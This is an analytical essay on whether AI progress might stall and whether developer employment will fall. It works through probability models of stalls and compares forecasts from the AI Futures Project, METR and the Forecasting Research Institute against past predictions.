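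The first step sounds convincing because people tend to imagine each cause failing separately. Suppose, with invented figures, that the four causes contribute equally and each has a 30% chance of failing within two years. If they fail independently, the chance that all four fail is 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. But growth only has to fall by more than half to count as a stall, so three failures are enough, and the chance of at least three is about 8%. If there is also a 10% chance of a single event that stops all four, the chance of a stall rises to about 18%.

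A loss of funding could stall progress, because training, long runs, experiments and AI assistance all need expensive chips. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that one of the sceptics' main points is that recent gains came with huge increases in money and computing power that may not continue. Some of the growth rates behind that spending cannot continue. Twyman, in *Daily AI Report from D.C*, notes that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing as fast as it did in early 2026, it would equal the output of the world economy in early 2028.

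A deliberate pause would also affect all four causes. Many forecasts leave this possibility out, even when the forecasters are calling for a pause.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives the best support for the second step. It describes agents completing very large software tasks with only moderately sophisticated harnesses, as long as the results took little effort and few resources to check. The rewrite of Bun was one such task. Most employers have never tried anything similar, and Shumer points out that many people judge AI by free versions that he says are more than a year behind the paid ones.

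However, if today's agents are enough to change employment, jobs will be affected whether or not progress stalls, so this argument does not support the prediction that progress will continue.

It also works better for some meanings of "affected" than for others. Wider use of existing agents would certainly change how more developers spend their day, and could reduce junior hiring further. Total employment is harder to change. Suppose today's agents could raise output per developer by 50%, and firms have so far achieved 20%. The remaining gain is 1.5/1.2, or 25%. If firms take three years to achieve it, it adds about 8% a year to output per developer. Including the growth that was normal before ChatGPT, the total is about 12% a year. In the less favourable of the last section's two demand examples, employment fell only when output per developer grew by more than about 18% a year. If firms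 caught up in a single year, total growth would reach 30%, and employment could fall that year.

Much of the unused ability may also be hard to use, because many companies lack the kind of tests that made the Bun rewrite possible.

The third step adds less than it seems to because good harnesses perform about equally well on bug fixes, and even doubling the time horizon with a better harness would equal only about four months of progress. Better harnesses might matter more on very long projects.

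### How the odds depend on the distance left

If the chance of a stall is q each year, the chance of getting through T years without one is

(1 − q)^T.

If the yearly chance of a stall, q, is an illustrative 15%, the chance of no stall is 72% over two years but only 44% over five. It drops below 50% after about 4.3 years. Someone can therefore be confident that progress will continue next year and still think a stall before the end of the decade is fairly likely.

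What counts as "affected" determines how many years of progress the prediction needs:

| Meaning of "affected" | Further progress needed | Chance of no stall first |
|---|---|---|
| Developers write less code by hand | None | 100% |
| Junior hiring falls | None, if AI caused the recent fall | 100% |
| Junior hiring falls | One year, if it didn't | 85% |
| Total employment falls | Two years | 72% |
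| Total employment falls | Five years | 44% |
| Total employment falls | Ten years | 20% |

The years in the table are assumptions, because nobody knows how capable agents must be before employers need fewer developers in total. This uncertainty matters more than whether q is 12% or 18%. Over five years, those two values give 53% and 37%, but changing the period from two years to ten makes a much larger difference.

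We don't know q, the yearly chance of a stall, either. Suppose it is equally likely to be 5% or 25%. The average is still 15%, but the chance of five years without a stall is now 51% instead of 44%, because progress would usually last that long if the lower figure were right. Two years without a stall would make the lower figure more likely, but would reduce the estimated risk for the following year only from 15% to about 13%. In this example, those two years are therefore weak evidence that progress will continue.

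A stall might only delay job losses. Suppose total developer employment would fall after five years of progress at the current rate, but progress slows to just under half that rate after two years. The remaining three years' worth of progress would take a little over six years, so employment would fall after about eight years instead of five. Developers would still lose their jobs, even though the prediction of no stall would have been wrong.

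### A forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project's latest forecast leaves very little time for a stall. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their forecast of a superhuman researcher assumes that nobody deliberately slows development much, though they urge companies to pause.

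They calculated the arrival of the superhuman researcher in several ways:

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speedups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speedup per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
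| Use the project's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate for November | February 2027 |

These dates are less independent than they look, because most of the methods use Anthropic's figures or METR's interpretation of them. If Anthropic is unusual, several of the methods will be wrong in the same direction.

Mother Jones reports that OpenAI released richer data in November and found only a small increase in its own rate of progress, on a measure similar to METR's main one. Its researchers still found AI valuable, and many used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of it a day.

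The forecast also depends on where the true figure falls in METR's wide range. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. METR's central estimates, that the pace has doubled and that AI accounts for 80% of the increase, imply about the same number. If the pace is only 1.3 times what it was and AI still accounts for 80% of the increase, AI is making progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues use 1.2 for May 2026 in one version of their calculation, so in that case AI's contribution would hardly have grown in six months.

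The AI Futures Project's earlier forecasts moved in both directions. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the dates had moved only slightly earlier and that the team felt "somewhat more confident". Less than three months later, METR's report described an outcome that the project's model had rated unlikely. Even the model's most aggressive version had given a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November.

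Large changes in forecasts show how uncertain the dates are, though forecasters should change their minds when they get important evidence. *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Zvi, who wrote it, thinks such changes go in the right direction and that many people should have made them months earlier, but he worries that some are now overreacting. He puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

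None of the project's milestones measures how many programmers have jobs. Its automated coder milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering, but the company doesn't have to do either. A haulage company might rather lose all its warehouse staff than all its trucks, yet it still employs warehouse staff. An AI company could likewise reach the milestone and keep every engineer, and other employers might be years behind it.

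### A panel that expects AGI around 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, along with "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

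The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' date moves to about 2057 if we include the 20% chance that it doesn't happen before 2100. This estimate combines the experts' median answers and interpolates between 2050 and 2065, the year by which they gave a 75% chance, again assuming it happens before 2100.

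Differences in definition explain little of the gap between the panel and the AI Futures Project. The panel's AGI must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The AI Futures Project's system for automating white-collar work must beat top experts at virtually all tasks, which requires at least as much ability. The panel adds requirements on price and commercial availability, and it answered before METR's November report, but those differences are unlikely to account for more than 20 years.

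The panel has changed its mind much more slowly than the AI Futures Project. Over nine months, experts raised their average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale. They may just be steadier, but they have also been wrong about near-term progress. In the same survey, the median expert predicted that the longest time horizon at 80% success would be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and would not reach eight hours until 2030. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model with a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. At METR's latest doubling time, the trend would grow from that to eight hours in about five months.

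Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers an earlier survey, from late 2025, which asked the panel about junior hiring at the 15 largest technology companies. People with up to one year of experience made up about 7% of new hires there, compared with 15% in 2019 and 2023. The median expert expected the share to stay near 7% through 2040 rather than fall much further. Some panellists named AI as a cause of the low share.

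### Scoring both sides

To score optimists and doubters by the same rule, we can count a forecast as settled only if its deadline has passed, events have already exceeded it, or the forecaster has withdrawn it. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent forecasts by September 2026. It scored one as correct, a gold medal for AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and four as wrong. The ledger collects the loudest predictions, so its record says little about more careful forecasters. Lifland and Kokotajlo provide a broader test by grading many of the predictions in *AI 2027*, including those that failed. Some settled forecasts from both sides are:

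| Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton: radiologists obsolete by 2021 | They weren't | Too fast |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code by 2025 | It wrote less | Too fast |
| Elon Musk: AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | It wasn't | Too fast |
| *AI 2027*: 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too fast |
| *AI 2027*: OpenAI's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly too slow |
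| Panel experts: 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | At least 33% | Too slow |
| Podcaster Rob Wiblin: AI development is in a slump, early 2026 | He withdrew this | Too slow |

Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code by May 2026, so Amodei's forecast may have been early rather than badly wrong, at least for his own company. The *AI 2027* forecast for SWE-bench Verified was almost impossible to meet, because an agent that failed all the flawed tasks could score no more than about 84%. GPT-5.2 reached 33%, a score the panel hadn't expected until the end of 2030, by solving only five of the test's 15 problems, according to a reader's comment on the article.

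The graders also disagree. The ledger scores Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 as wrong. *AI 2027* made a similar forecast, that AI systems would function more like employees that year, and Lifland and Kokotajlo judge it to have been fairly accurate. Without an agreed measure, either side can cite a forecast like this as evidence.

Both of the table's forecasts about how AI would change people's work, Hinton's and Amodei's, were too fast, while some forecasts about its abilities were too fast and others too slow. Other forecasters have also underestimated those abilities. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made predictions for 2026 on 14 January and by the next month found those for software engineering much too conservative, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026). Zvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected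 AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. This sample is small and not random, but it gives some reason to be more sceptical of a date for mass job losses than of a forecast that agents will keep getting better at checkable tasks.

Vague or distant forecasts give doubters an advantage because they are hard to prove wrong. In October 2025, the programmer Andrej Karpathy said AGI was about a decade away. By December, according to Twyman, he had tried the new coding agents and was describing his profession as "being dramatically refactored." He had changed his mind about the agents, but nobody can show that AGI is later than he forecast until 2035. People who predict a plateau often don't specify which measure will stop rising, or when. The forecast that growth would slow once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing power is better because it named a measure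 and a date. *METR Time Horizons* combines that forecast with a median of three years to AGI, so people who expect a slowdown don't all expect a long wait.

Some forecasters benefit if others believe them. Shumer runs an AI company and invests in the field. Pichai was speaking to investors, and Lee notes that Block's share price soared after its chief executive announced AI-related layoffs. The AI Futures Project wants development to slow down, and alarming forecasts help make that case. People can also be too close to those they assess. METR takes no money from AI companies, but Mother Jones reports that METR has acknowledged its staff's strong social ties to employees there, and that Cotra is married to Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board. These interests and ties don't show that a forecast is wrong, but they matter more when outsiders can't check the evidence, as with the redacted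 parts of METR's report.

Several forecasts can be checked in 2027. Anthropic forecast powerful AI for early that year, and by December it should be clear whether a superhuman AI researcher has arrived and whether the growth of time horizons has slowed. Payroll data will take longer to show whether employers need fewer developers.
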